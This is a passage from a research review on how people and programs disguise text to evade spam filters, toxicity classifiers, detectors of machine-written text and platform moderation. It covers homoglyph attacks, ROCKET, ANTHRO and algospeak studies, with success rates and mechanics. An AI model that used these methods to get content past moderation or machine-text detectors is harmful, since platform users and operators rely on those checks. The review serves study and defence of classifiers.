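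Training a filter on other disguises doesn't help much with lookalike characters (homoglyphs). In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained their own filters on several kinds of altered text message and tested them on others. The filters did well on new kinds of change that resembled the training ones, but much worse on homoglyphs. The study also tested three messaging apps and three commercial spam services, using only changes that survived delivery to a real phone. All six missed more than 5 per cent of ordinary spam, and altered messages evaded them all to some extent.

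Salman and colleagues recommend running several filters with different tokenizers, because a change that fools one often fails against another. Their most effective version blocks a message even if only a minority of the filters classify it as spam. It also blocks more legitimate messages, so they advise a stricter rule for blocking messages such as bank codes.

### Detectors of machine-written text

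Lookalike characters also mislead programs that try to tell whether a language model wrote a text. *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020) reports that a detector based on RoBERTa recognised only 0.26 per cent of machine-written texts after every "e" and "a" was replaced with a Cyrillic lookalike. Replacing vowels lowered detection more than replacing the same number of consonants.

Many detectors use a language model to calculate how predictable each token is, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) tested seven such detectors, setting each one's threshold to wrongly flag about 5 per cent of human texts. The table shows the share of 5,149 machine-written texts that each detector caught.

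| Detector | Unaltered | With homoglyphs | With invisible spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood | 61.3% | 91.4% | 100.0% |
| Rank | 47.9% | 67.2% | 66.6% |
| Log rank | 63.8% | 90.2% | 99.7% |
| LRR | 66.1% | 76.4% | 78.9% |
| Entropy | 34.7% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| Entropy gap | 75.1% | 40.6% | 45.6% |
| Binoculars | 80.0% | 37.6% | 99.1% |

Five of the seven detectors caught more of the disguised texts than of the unaltered ones, whichever disguise was used. Binoculars, which did best on unaltered text, missed most of the texts with homoglyphs but caught nearly all of those with invisible spaces.

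The likely reason is that the disguises changed almost every token. In the typical text, the edit distance between the original and altered tokens was 96 per cent of the maximum for homoglyphs and 98 per cent for invisible spaces. A text with an invisible space between its letters repeats the same few tokens, which a language model can easily predict. The detectors treat this predictability as a sign of machine writing.

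The high scores therefore don't mean that the detectors recognised machine writing despite the hidden characters. The human texts used to measure false alarms were unaltered, so the test can't show how a person's essay with the same hidden characters would score. If the essay scored as high as the machine-written texts, the detector would wrongly label it as machine-written. People can accidentally copy invisible characters from a web page, so a detector should remove them before it calculates a score.

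## Attacks built from misspellings that people wrote, 2018 to 2023

Cooper's team studied lookalike characters in real tweets. Most other attacks on text classifiers came from researchers, who wrote rules for altering words and had a program try many versions until one fooled the classifier. From 2018, several teams objected that nobody had encountered an attacker who worked this way. Others started collecting the misspellings that people type.

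### An attacker nobody has met

The objection first arose over images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked at more than fifty papers on defences against small changes to a classifier's input. Nearly all assumed that the attacker receives a random example and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked who would accept those limits, and listed five kinds of attacker by what they are free to do:

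- make a change that nobody could detect
- make any change that preserves the content of a given item
- submit anything that looks unsuspicious
- submit anything that delivers a particular content
- submit anything at all

Gilmer and colleagues could think of plausible cases for every kind of attack except the first. Somebody illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture freely, because viewers will put up with it to see the fight. A spammer has even more freedom and can rewrite the whole message, as long as it still advertises the product. Gilmer and colleagues praised an earlier spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley because it was built to resist misspelt words, which spammers were using at the time.

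Text researchers had also adopted the idea that changes should be undetectable. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) held that a practical attack should go unnoticed and keep the grammar correct. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) disagreed, arguing that someone posting abuse wants to get past the filter and be understood, and doesn't care whether the disguise shows. They also see only whether the post goes up, can't make hundreds of attempts, and probably know nothing about language models. The paper cites a synonym attack that replaced "toaster" with "wassailer", a change no abusive commenter would make.

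Their own attack, ROCKET, needs only the classifier's decision. It first adds harmless words such as "peace" to the beginning or end of the text. Then it picks a few words at random and tries random edits on them: a space, an extra character, a missing letter, a swap or a replacement. It moves on to other words until the text gets past the classifier or no words are left.

Chen and colleagues compared ROCKET with earlier attacks on BERT, giving each attack access only to BERT's decisions. The table shows success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets. The last column shows people's ratings, from 0 to 2, of how well successful attacks on toxic texts preserved the abusive meaning.

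| Attack | Abusive tweets | Toxic Wikipedia comments | Enron emails | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 10.4% (78) | 12.5% (202) | 0.1% (682) | 0.87 |
| BERT-Attack (words suggested by BERT) | 56.8% (139) | 40.4% (451) | 1.4% (2,955) | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4% (22) | 57.6% (46) | 0.0% (182) | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% (19) | 64.2% (79) | 6.5% (57) | 1.98 |

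The ratings are the best evidence for Chen's argument. Attacks that replaced whole words often removed the insult they were meant to get past the classifier, so their success rates overstate how well they worked. In the spam column, hardly any attack worked without access to scores, which is reassuring for email providers.

ROCKET still differs from how real users behave, however. Chen and colleagues based its rules partly on real users' posts, but also on earlier papers, practitioners' experience and their own intuition. Its rules for editing letters closely resemble TextBugger's. Few people would try 19 versions of a rude tweet, let alone 79 of a comment.

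Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made the broadest version of the complaint in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They argue that attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against sophisticated ones. In a talk in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also examined phishing pages that a security company's detector had been unsure about, of which there were about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and the few others that the team examined closely used tricks known for decades.

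The sample came from pages the detector was unsure about, so it could have missed the most successful attacks, the pages that fooled the detector completely. The team's answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Their description of Facebook's spam detection is more useful for moderation and covers defenses that an experiment on a single classifier leaves out. Several layers check each event, and the first ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send repeated queries. Deep learning matters most in the last layer, which few events reach. The result combines several layers and is delayed, so an attacker can't easily tell which change helped.

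Query counts also leave out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the argument about gradients to argue that most defences against gradient-based attacks are not worthwhile for systems that detect network intrusions.

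### Why search for the worst case anyway

If no permitted edit changes a classifier's answer, no user can get past it with those edits, whether they calculate gradients, guess or copy someone else, so the defender doesn't have to predict what people will do. Gilmer and colleagues accept the underlying reasoning that a more powerful attacker can always imitate a weaker one. If a defence appears to do better against the more powerful attacker, something is wrong with the test.

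A search program can also find in minutes a spelling that users might take a long time to discover, so the operator can fix the fault before the spelling spreads. Gilmer and colleagues agree that errors found this way are still errors and worth removing if possible.

Gradients only speed up the search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without them could use much the same strategy by making random changes and keeping the best one. Not every attacker needs to be an expert, either. *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2022) predicts that many will use public attack programs. Large groups can also search without a program, as Instagram users did when they moved from one blocked hashtag to the next.

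Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, added a dissenting passage to their paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easy they are to find, how reliably they can be repeated and whether other models share them. Hosseini's respellings of "idiot" and "stupid" were dangerous because they could be reused.

I think this reply mostly succeeds as a case for testing.

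It is weaker support for any particular defence, because each defence protects only against the permitted edits and often reduces accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can submit unaltered items and wait for a mistake, and a defence that increases mistakes on ordinary text helps that attacker.

The earlier results of training BERT on Charmer's edits show how to weigh the two. The training cost 5.2 points of accuracy on unaltered film reviews. Accuracy under Charmer's one-edit attack (clean accuracy times the share of attacks that failed) rose from 92.4 × 0.36 = 33.3 per cent to 87.2 × 0.80 = 69.8 per cent, a gain of 36.5 points. The training pays off if the share of attacked texts is greater than

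5.2 / (5.2 + 36.5) ≈ 0.12

or about one text in eight. This counts all errors as equally bad, and it assumes that every attacker is as good as Charmer. If most people use weaker disguises, the gain is smaller and the share has to be higher.

### Ten ways to damage a word

Eger and Benz wanted a test closer to what people do on social media. They consider paraphrase an implausible attack there because, to find the right substitute words, users would need to know the training data or how the model works, or have unlimited access to its predictions. But anyone can insert an underscore or misspell a name, so their benchmark, Zéroe, changes only characters. The paper's summary mentions nine kinds of change, but its catalogue lists ten.

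The table shows how well RoBERTa ranked toxic comments above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.93 on unaltered comments. For the last column, Eger and Benz trained it on every kind of change except the one in the test.

| Change | "Attacks" might become | 20% of words | 80% of words | 80% of words, after training on the other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner letters shuffled | aacttks | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
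| All letters shuffled | tstkaac | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Symbols inserted | at:ta:ck:s | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Vowels removed | ttcks | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Last letter removed | attack | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Words joined | attacksare | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Keyboard typos | attaxks | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Natural errors | attacs | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Phonetic respelling | attaks | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
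| Lookalike characters | attacķṣ | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

With a fifth of the words altered, only lookalike characters lowered the score by more than 0.03. The natural errors, taken from Wikipedia's edit history, had little effect even at the heaviest setting. They are the only changes in the table that people made, but those people were trying to write correctly. Eger and Benz suggest that such errors were already common in the toxic comments used for training.

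The phonetic result probably understates the threat, because the program changed few words. It turned each word into sounds and then back into letters, which often gave the original spelling, and it discarded respellings that sounded too different.

The last column is a fairer test of a defence than training and testing on the same disguise. Gilmer's team had recommended holding back whole families of changes in this way, because a defender can't know what attackers will try next. Training on the other nine kinds helped against every change except removing the last letter. But it also raised the score on unaltered comments to 0.96 or 0.97, so part of the improvement was not specific to disguised text.

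### Indexing misspellings by sound

Eger and Benz chose plausible changes but used a program to select and alter the words. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead collected altered words that people had written. They extracted more than 600,000 variant spellings of abusive and ordinary words from more than 18 million texts in nine collections, including Wikipedia and Reddit comments, tweets, news comments and search queries. They chose collections with plenty of offensive text because they expected to find many disguised spellings there.

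The program ANTHRO finds variants of a word using a modified form of Soundex, an old method for matching surnames that sound alike. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and replaces the remaining consonants with digits, giving similar consonants the same digit. For example, "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530.

Le and colleagues changed Soundex in two ways. Their version treats lookalikes such as "0" and "o" as the same character. It can also keep more than one letter at the start, which separates words that ordinary Soundex would confuse. With two letters kept, as in their tests, "democrats" and "demokRATs" share the code DE5263, because "c" and "k" both become 2.

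A shared code isn't enough, because quite different words can have one. ANTHRO therefore also limits the edit distance, and the tests allowed only one edit. Applied to "idiot", the two conditions work like this:

| Spelling | Code | Edits from "idiot" | Can ANTHRO use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | ID300 | 1 | Yes, if it is in the collection |
| idoit | ID300 | 2 | No, too many edits |
| idiom | ID500 | 1 | No, different code |

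Edit distance alone could not separate "idiiot" from "idiom", but the code can, because it gives "t" and "m" different digits. The last requirement is that somebody wrote the spelling in one of the nine collections.

The attack itself works like TextBugger, except that it replaces each important word with whichever collected variant lowers the classifier's score most.

To check how realistic the spellings were, Le and colleagues generated disguised spellings of more than 3,000 offensive words and searched for them in 34 million news comments. The comments contained 55.7 per cent of ANTHRO's spellings and 7.1 per cent of TextBugger's. ANTHRO had an advantage because its spellings came from similar comments. The totals were closer, at about 16,000 spellings for ANTHRO and 11,000 for TextBugger, because TextBugger generated many more spellings overall.

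### Can a program undo them?

Le and colleagues argue that disguised spellings generated by fixed rules are easy to undo. If a program replaces each letter with an accented or lookalike version, a defender can reverse the replacements. Human misspellings follow no fixed rules. People capitalise part of a word to make a pun ("democRATs"), hyphenate it ("de-pres-sion") or repeat a letter any number of times ("diiirty").

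To test this, they put three cleaning steps in front of the classifiers: one for accents, one for lookalikes and NeuSpell, a neural spelling corrector. The table averages the attacks' success rates over three collections of toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying.

| Attack | BERT, no added cleaning | BERT, all three steps | RoBERTa, no added cleaning | RoBERTa, all three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
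| VIPER | 7% | 11% | 100% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 2% | 44% | 2% |
| TextBugger | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
| ANTHRO | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% |
| ANTHRO and TextBugger combined | 89% | 83% | 92% | 91% |

The claim holds for VIPER, which used accents here and did badly on BERT from the start because BERT's tokenizer removes them. It also holds for DeepWordBug as Le's team ran it, with lookalike characters. But Gao's team had designed DeepWordBug to swap, delete and insert letters, so its sharp drop in success here is weak evidence about ordinary typos generated by rules. TextBugger makes such typos, and it still succeeded about two thirds of the time after all the cleaning.

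The evidence that human spellings are harder to correct comes entirely from RoBERTa. Adding the spelling corrector to the other two steps lowered ANTHRO's success rate on RoBERTa by only 3 points, compared with 18 for TextBugger. On BERT, it lowered both by 12. The BERT model ignored capitalization and RoBERTa didn't, so ANTHRO's advantage on RoBERTa probably comes from spellings such as "democRATs", which TextBugger can't use. An operator could remove much of that advantage by converting comments to lower case before classifying them.

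ANTHRO's clearer advantage is that people can read its spellings. Le and colleagues showed people pairs of altered comments, one from ANTHRO and one from TextBugger, and asked which better preserved the original meaning. ANTHRO scored 0.82 with online workers and 0.75 with professional annotators, where 0.5 means no preference. It scored 0.71 and 0.70 when they asked which comment a person was more likely to have written. TextBugger turned "garbage" into "garage" and "dumb" into "dub", while ANTHRO used "gaarbage" and "dummb". The study did not include DeepWordBug, but readers in Chen's study gave DeepWordBug's attacks on toxic texts only about half the possible marks for preserving the meaning.

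### Training on what people wrote

Le and colleagues built two defences. The first was a classifier that reads only the sound codes, so it can't distinguish two spellings with the same code. It resisted ANTHRO, but the combined attack could still defeat it with TextBugger's typos, which often change the code. The second, BERT trained further on human misspellings from a separate collection of news comments, resisted the combined attack best.

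Le and colleagues also tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments. Its score fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when they replaced a quarter of the words in each sentence with randomly chosen misspellings that people had written, and to 0.82 when they replaced half. The retrained BERT stayed fairly steady. They call the score precision, but since every comment was toxic, it was presumably the share that Perspective caught.

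When the combined attack searched for the most damaging spellings, Perspective's score fell to 0.12, so the search did far more damage than the use of human spellings. ANTHRO makes the words more realistic, but it still assumes that the attacker sees a score after every attempt, which Chen and Apruzzese had objected to.

Röttger's HateCheck, which tests fixed sentences without searching for spellings that fool the classifier, also found a moderate effect. Altered spelling lowered the share of hateful sentences that Perspective caught by about 10 to 30 percentage points. These figures and the 0.82 are probably better guides than the 0.12 to how Perspective would have handled a user who picked a familiar disguise and posted once.

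### What a collection leaves out

ANTHRO's matching rules exclude many of the disguises people use. With a limit of one edit, ANTHRO can't find "1d10t" or "i.d.i.o.t" as variants of "idiot". It also misses "eediot", which starts with different letters, and "walnut", which is neither pronounced nor spelled like "idiot". The sound codes were designed for English, so other languages would need their own.

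The collection also doesn't record why people wrote what they did, whether a filter checked the comment, or whether the same person tried other spellings first. "Dirrrty" may be a disguise, a joke or emphasis, and a misspelt insult may be a typing error. Le and colleagues kept the full dictionary private to prevent misuse, which makes it harder for other researchers to study these questions.

Any collection of misspellings becomes outdated as people invent new ones. Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker moves first, because the defender can then train on examples of the attack. Testing on old misspellings gives the defender that advantage, but a real site has to classify new spellings with a model trained on older ones. Le's team trained and attacked with separate collections, but didn't separate them by date. A stricter test would train a classifier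 on misspellings up to a certain month and measure how many new ones it recognised in the following months.

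## Algospeak: what users change, why, and how often

Research on algospeak starts with the people who change their words because they think a program is reading them.

The word "algospeak" blends "algorithm" and "speak" and dates from about 2021. A Washington Post article by Taylor Lorenz made it widely known in April 2022. By then TikTok users were writing "le dollar bean" for "lesbian", and anti-vaccination groups on Facebook had renamed themselves "dance party" and "dinner party". In a poll reported by Forbes in September 2022, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation.

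People disguised words to evade moderation before the term "algospeak" existed. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, points out that Chinese internet users long ago developed many euphemisms to get past keyword censorship, and Instagram users were respelling blocked hashtags in the early 2010s. TikTok added uncertainty because its recommendation algorithm picks the videos each user sees, so a creator can lose most of an audience without any notice. Users call this shadowbanning, and they can rarely tell whether a video was suppressed or people simply didn't like it.

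Some writers now use "algospeak" more loosely. Adam Aleksic's 2025 book *Algospeak* applies the term to any change in language caused mainly by the constraints of online platforms. That definition includes slang that no filter has ever blocked, so a study's count of algospeak depends on which definition it uses.

### What people change

Only some algospeak consists of character edits. In June 2022, Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug, whose work Zhao builds on, collected 70 well-known examples from news articles and social media posts. Of these, 21 include an emoji, and 13 replace letters with a digit or symbol, as in "bl00d". Most of the others are sound-alikes, abbreviations and code words. The table sorts some examples by form and gives each one's Levenshtein distance from the ordinary word.

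| Form | Example | Ordinary word | Character edit? | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit or symbol for a letter | le$bian | lesbian | Yes | 1 |
| Abbreviation | blk | black | Yes | 2 |
| Swapped beginnings of words | blink in lio | link in bio | Yes | 2 |
| Respelling by sound | seggs | sex | Yes | 3 |
| Word that sounds similar | corn | porn | Yes, but the result is another word | 1 |
| Symbol read aloud | le dollar bean | lesbian | No | 9 |
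| Emoji | 🌽 | porn | No | 4 |
| Code word | unalive | kill | No | 6 |

The corn emoji stands for "corn", a sound-alike for "porn". The emoji has no letters from which a program could recover the original word, so the program must either have learned what the emoji means or infer it from the rest of the post.

The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle uses symbols, numbers and asterisks in sensitive words on TikTok but avoids code words, according to *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, presumably because it can't assume that its viewers know what "unalive" means. Regular users can expect each other to know such words, and may also enjoy the wordplay. In *They Edited Out Her Nip Nops*, Calhoun and Fawcett (2023) found that TikTok creators altered words about race, gender and sexuality most often. The habit then spread to subjects at little risk of censorship, where people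 used it as a joke or to comment on moderation itself.

Much algospeak never reaches a text classifier. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) sorts TikTok users' strategies across writing, speech and images, and treats them as an emerging style of online communication that uses the app's features. Creators combine the three, for example by saying a word aloud and misspelling it in the caption, or by writing the first half of a word and finishing it with a gesture.

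### Nineteen TikTok creators

To find people to interview, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) searched TikTok for each of their 70 terms and wrote to 198 creators whose videos used one. Nineteen agreed to talk in June and July 2022. Fifteen lived in the United States, two in Britain and two in Canada. They were 19 to 32 years old and had 14,000 to 554,000 followers.

Most of the creators wanted to avoid penalties for videos they believed were within TikTok's rules, while making sure their audience could still find and understand the videos. Their topics included sex education, gay and lesbian life, race, sexual assault, books, comedy and pole dancing. The study does not show that algospeak is usually harmless. The researchers excluded videos that displayed graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism, partly to protect themselves, so they were unlikely to meet anyone who used algospeak to hide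 abuse.

The creators learned what to change by trial and error, by reading the guidelines and by copying each other. One said their videos were "constantly" taken down before they started altering words. Another said TikTok suppressed a video about LGBTQ+ issues ten times and showed it on the main feed only on the eleventh attempt, when the video used a lot of algospeak.

They had four complaints about the moderation. First, they said it ignored context. A creator who taught about sexual assault said that TikTok had removed a video for harassment because it contained the word "harassment", but that the word got through when partly censored. Second, many found removals random, such as the removal of a joke about a sculpture in Chicago. Third, they thought the system missed real violations. A sex educator lost a video with an anatomical diagram but kept seeing explicit videos and hate speech.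 Finally, nearly half believed that TikTok was biased against gay, Black or disabled users.

These are the creators' own explanations, and they could be wrong about individual videos. Many suspected that other users had reported them out of spite, which would have nothing to do with spelling. The researchers also found one piece of evidence that didn't depend on anyone's memory. When they searched for "ouid" (weed), "sewer slide" (suicide) and "kermit sewer slide" (commit suicide), TikTok returned no videos, only a reminder of its guidelines or a helpline number. So by June 2022 TikTok's search function recognised at least three disguised terms, but this doesn't establish that TikTok also removed videos containing them.

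Most creators considered algospeak effective, and one put its success rate at 90 per cent. But they had noticed that terms stopped working once they became popular. Several said that TikTok easily detected "s3x" and that a new word such as "unalive" lasted longer than a changed spelling. If they were right, users have a reason to abandon changed spellings, the kind of disguise that spelling correctors and certified defences handle best. Nobody in the study measured this, though, and a creator who switches to a new word and then gets more views can't know that the word was the cause.

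Creators who showed some skin added the undisguised label "fake body", believing that TikTok would then not count the videos as nudity. This resembles the spammers' trick of adding innocent words, except that the creators added text to change how a program classified a picture.

### Arabic without its dots

In political disputes, users have better evidence that a filter exists. In May 2021, during protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood of Jerusalem, Instagram removed posts and blocked hashtags about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. Hyperallergic's *People Are Using an Ancient Method of Writing Arabic*, citing BuzzFeed News, reports that the company's moderation system had treated the name as that of a terrorist organisation, which is the Scunthorpe problem on a much larger scale.

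Arabic-speaking users responded by leaving the dots off their letters, as scribes did more than a thousand years ago. The modern letters for b, t and th share one shape and differ only in their dots, and n and y also take that shape in the middle of a word. Experienced readers can usually tell from context which letter a writer means. Unicode has separate codes for undotted letters, so a program receives different characters. The Arabic word for Palestine has six letters, three of them dotted, so removing the dots takes three replacements.

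A table of lookalikes can't restore the dots, because one undotted shape may stand for five letters. A filter could instead remove the dots from both the comment and the list of banned words before comparing them. That would catch the disguised words, but it would also mistake ordinary words for banned ones when they differ only in their dots.

In *Lexical algorithmic resistance* (2025), Hosny and Nasef collected Facebook data to find the most common disguises among Arab users who believed the platform was censoring pro-Palestinian posts. The practice grew after the war began in October 2023, and the techniques and favourite words varied by region. Besides writing in undotted script, users broke words into syllables, as Hosny and Nasef describe in *What Happens When Your Voice Is Algorithmically Silenced?* (2025).

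Hosny and Nasef call this resistance and clearly sympathize with the users. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who should set the Standards?*, collected 448 Arabic posts about the conflict that Facebook had deleted, to study how Arab users judged its moderation. The deletions don't show whether a different spelling would have kept the posts up.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, used interviews, focus groups and surveys to study the moderation of North African Arabic dialects. CDT (2024) reports that users adopted algospeak because they believed platforms were censoring them for political reasons. Many of these users also found the reporting tools useless and organised mass reports of posts they objected to.

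Users may also disguise words to hide them from other people. Palestinian activists told Hasan, Nazzal and Zidani (2025) about surveillance by social media companies, the Israeli occupation, the Palestinian government, employers and their own families. In attack experiments, researchers treat human readers as the audience and test whether they can still understand the text. But some readers were a danger to these activists, and a spelling that everybody could read immediately would have protected them only from the software.

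### Counting altered captions in Chinese videos

Interviews can't show how often people alter words. Zhao counted alterations in 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels that summarise films in Chinese. In these videos, a narrator tells the story while captions appear in the picture. Creators alter the captions but usually leave the narration alone, so the audio records the word they meant.

Most of the channels probably make their videos for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Zhao found accounts with the same name and content there for 73 of the 96, generally with many more followers. The videos are a promising place to look for algospeak because they have a lot of text and film plots often involve murder. Videos on less violent subjects, such as pets, would presumably contain less.

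A computer vision program extracted the captions. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then picked out words in which Latin letters seemed to replace Chinese characters and guessed the originals. The letters usually come from Pinyin, the standard way to write Chinese sounds in Latin letters. For example, 警察 ("police", jingcha in Pinyin) becomes j察, and 公务员 ("civil servant", gongwuyuan) becomes gwy. Zhao checked the model's suggestions by hand, kept 2,067 altered terms, and searched all the captions for the altered and ordinary forms.

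About 80 per cent of channels altered at least one word, but only 15 per cent of videos contained an altered word. The table shows how often creators altered words for each topic.

| Topic | Altered | Left unaltered | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.2% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 167,343 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.2% |
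| Police | 8,391 | 255,548 | 3.2% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 58,269 | 2.6% |
| "First", "most" and similar words | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.8% |
| Money | 2,677 | 240,813 | 1.1% |
| All 15 topic groups | 89,765 | 3,223,910 | 2.7% |

Even among words that somebody had altered at least once, 97 per cent of occurrences had the ordinary spelling. Creators in about 30 per cent of channels altered more than a tenth of the listed words, while most altered far fewer.

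The true figures are higher, because Zhao counted only Latin letters and left out emoji, words that creators split up or skipped, and code words such as "Uncle Hat" for a police officer. GPT-4o may also have missed some altered words, and Zhao chose a reliable dictionary over a complete one. If TikTok creators are right that code words outlast altered spellings, the undercount could be large.

Some subjects hardly appear in the dictionary, including variations on Xi Jinping's name and terms for gay and lesbian people. Zhao suggests that creators avoid these subjects because they expect severe consequences. *@lgosp3@k* (erynn young, 2024) describes the same choice on TikTok, where users who believe the platform monitors everything may stop talking about a topic, while those who believe the monitoring has gaps try to get through them. A low count of disguised words can therefore mean either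 that people feel free to speak plainly or that they are avoiding the subject.

### Belief and enforcement

Chinese creators can use commercial programs to check a script for risky words before posting it. Zhao restored the original words in a 5 per cent sample of the caption text and ran it through two of these checkers, Cizhua and Check51. The sample contained 171 words that creators had altered. At least one checker flagged 61 of them, or 35.7 per cent, and the other 110 passed both.

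The programs also flagged words that the creators had left alone, Cizhua 947 times and Check51 3,116 times. The companies have a reason to flag too much, since a missed word would embarrass them more than a false alarm. The two programs often gave different reasons for the same word. Cizhua's most common reason was uncivilised or violent language, and Check51's was that the word might break China's advertising law or had appeared in a penalty case.

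That law forbids merchants from making absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first", and platforms enforce it strictly. As a result, film narrators who aren't selling anything have started to disguise "first" in their captions too, even when it only means the first thing that happens.

Douyin says ordinary users don't need to disguise their words. Its vice president, Liang Li, said that terms such as 米 ("rice"), which people write in place of "money", are "just rumors being spread around". Li blamed unofficial guides that list supposedly sensitive words and said the restrictions applied only to e-commerce. Douyin publishes language rules for merchants, with examples of algospeak that it discourages, so Li's denial is about secret lists for other users. The company also says it can recognise altered sensitive words, so if both claims are true, most of the disguises in Zhao's collection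 are useless.

Zhao concludes that users' beliefs about moderation shape algospeak more than moderation itself does, and that creators keep using it because they don't trust the platform's assurances. They see other people penalised, or their own view counts drop for no clear reason, and accept the explanation circulating among creators. This fits the disguised "first" well, and also the TikTok interviews, in which people said they were speculating.

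The captions alone can't prove it, however. Zhao had no record of which videos Douyin removed or showed to fewer people, and Douyin's account of its own filter isn't independent evidence. Some creators may have been reacting to real restrictions.

Zhao also looked at 498 videos in which the creator had inserted an advertisement. The share of altered words was 1.3 percentage points lower than in comparable videos, although Zhao had expected more disguised words where money was at stake. Words about police were altered 1.3 per cent of the time in videos with advertisements, compared with 3.3 per cent in videos without them that the same channels posted on the same days. But words such as "first" and "most" were altered more often in the videos with advertisements, 3.0 per cent of the time compared with 2.2 per cent. The advertising law applies most clearly to these videos, so the increase for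 superlatives suggests that creators pay attention to real rules as well as rumours. The drop in other disguises remains unexplained.

Users are right that programs read their posts. TikTok reported that it removed 150 million videos between July and September 2024, and that automated systems had flagged 120 million of them. But users mostly don't know which words count against them. The most direct way to find out would be to post many pairs of videos that differ only in whether one word is disguised, then compare how many of each version the platform removes and how many people see the rest. Neither the interviews nor Zhao's counts included such a test.

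### Insults on Weibo and Reddit

The film narrators were disguising harmless plot summaries. For abuse, the best recent counts come from *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), for which Zhang, Shen and colleagues collected 620,045 posts from January 2024 to May 2025. Of these, 239,880 came from the Chinese network Weibo and the rest from Reddit. The posts are about otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women, and about other video games for comparison.

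Two experienced players labelled 4,308 posts by hand. For each platform, the team then chose the language model whose labels best matched theirs and had it label the remaining posts and explain its decisions. A word counted as a toxic span if it appeared in both a toxic post and the model's explanation. This produced 4,013 different Chinese spans and 606 English ones from the otome communities, and the researchers sorted these spans by type.

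| Type of variation | Weibo | Reddit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.5% | 16.2% | "salty", for someone who is upset |
| Abbreviation to letters | 6.6% | 5.1% | "sb", from the Pinyin for "idiot" |
| Substitution of characters or symbols | 5.0% | 0.3% | 辣鸡 ("spicy chicken"), which sounds like "rubbish" |
| Emoji | 1.8% | 1.2% | an emoji that expresses disgust |
| Any of these | 39.9% | 22.8% | |

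The bottom row is a poor estimate of evasion because most of it is slang such as "salty", which people don't use to get past a filter. Zhang and colleagues say that such terms may signal group membership. Without slang and memes, the totals fall to 13.4 per cent on Weibo and 6.6 per cent on Reddit, and people probably use some of the abbreviations still counted just because they are quick to type.

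The percentages are also based on distinct spans, not posts, so an insult that appeared once counts as much as one that appeared a thousand times. On Reddit, 0.3 per cent of 606 spans is just two spellings. Variation was much more common when counted by post. Of the 24,311 toxic Weibo posts, 16,700 (69 per cent) contained some form of it.

The Reddit figure for substitution may be too low because the program extracted only unbroken runs of at least two letters as English words. That rule would split "st.upid" into "st" and "upid" and find nothing in "1d10t". It would also miss every emoji, but the table includes some from Reddit, so the researchers must have found part of the material another way. The difference between the platforms may still be real, because Chinese has many characters with the same sound, which makes substitution easy, and Weibo users have had more practice at avoiding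 keyword filters.

All these figures count only posts that the language model identified as toxic. On the hand-labelled posts, the models missed 20 per cent of the toxic ones on Weibo and 22 per cent on Reddit. The most effective disguises are likely to be among the misses, because a disguise that evades detection leaves no toxic span to count. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their percentages as lower bounds.

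The figures could instead overstate how common disguises are, because the team excluded posts marked as deleted or removed. If moderators and filters had removed plain insults more readily than disguised ones, the remaining posts would contain a higher share of disguises than people originally wrote. The percentages are best read as describing abuse that the platform left up and the model still recognised.

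Toxic Weibo posts with slang, substitutions or other variations averaged 27 comments, compared with 8 for plainly worded toxic posts. They were also reposted about twice as often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Weibo shows toxic posts to fewer people and that the variations may help posts avoid this. But a post full of fan slang is also more likely to be part of a quarrel among fans, who would have commented anyway. Post length could also contribute, since a longer post has more room for both slang and something to argue about.

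### The assumed attacker and the real user

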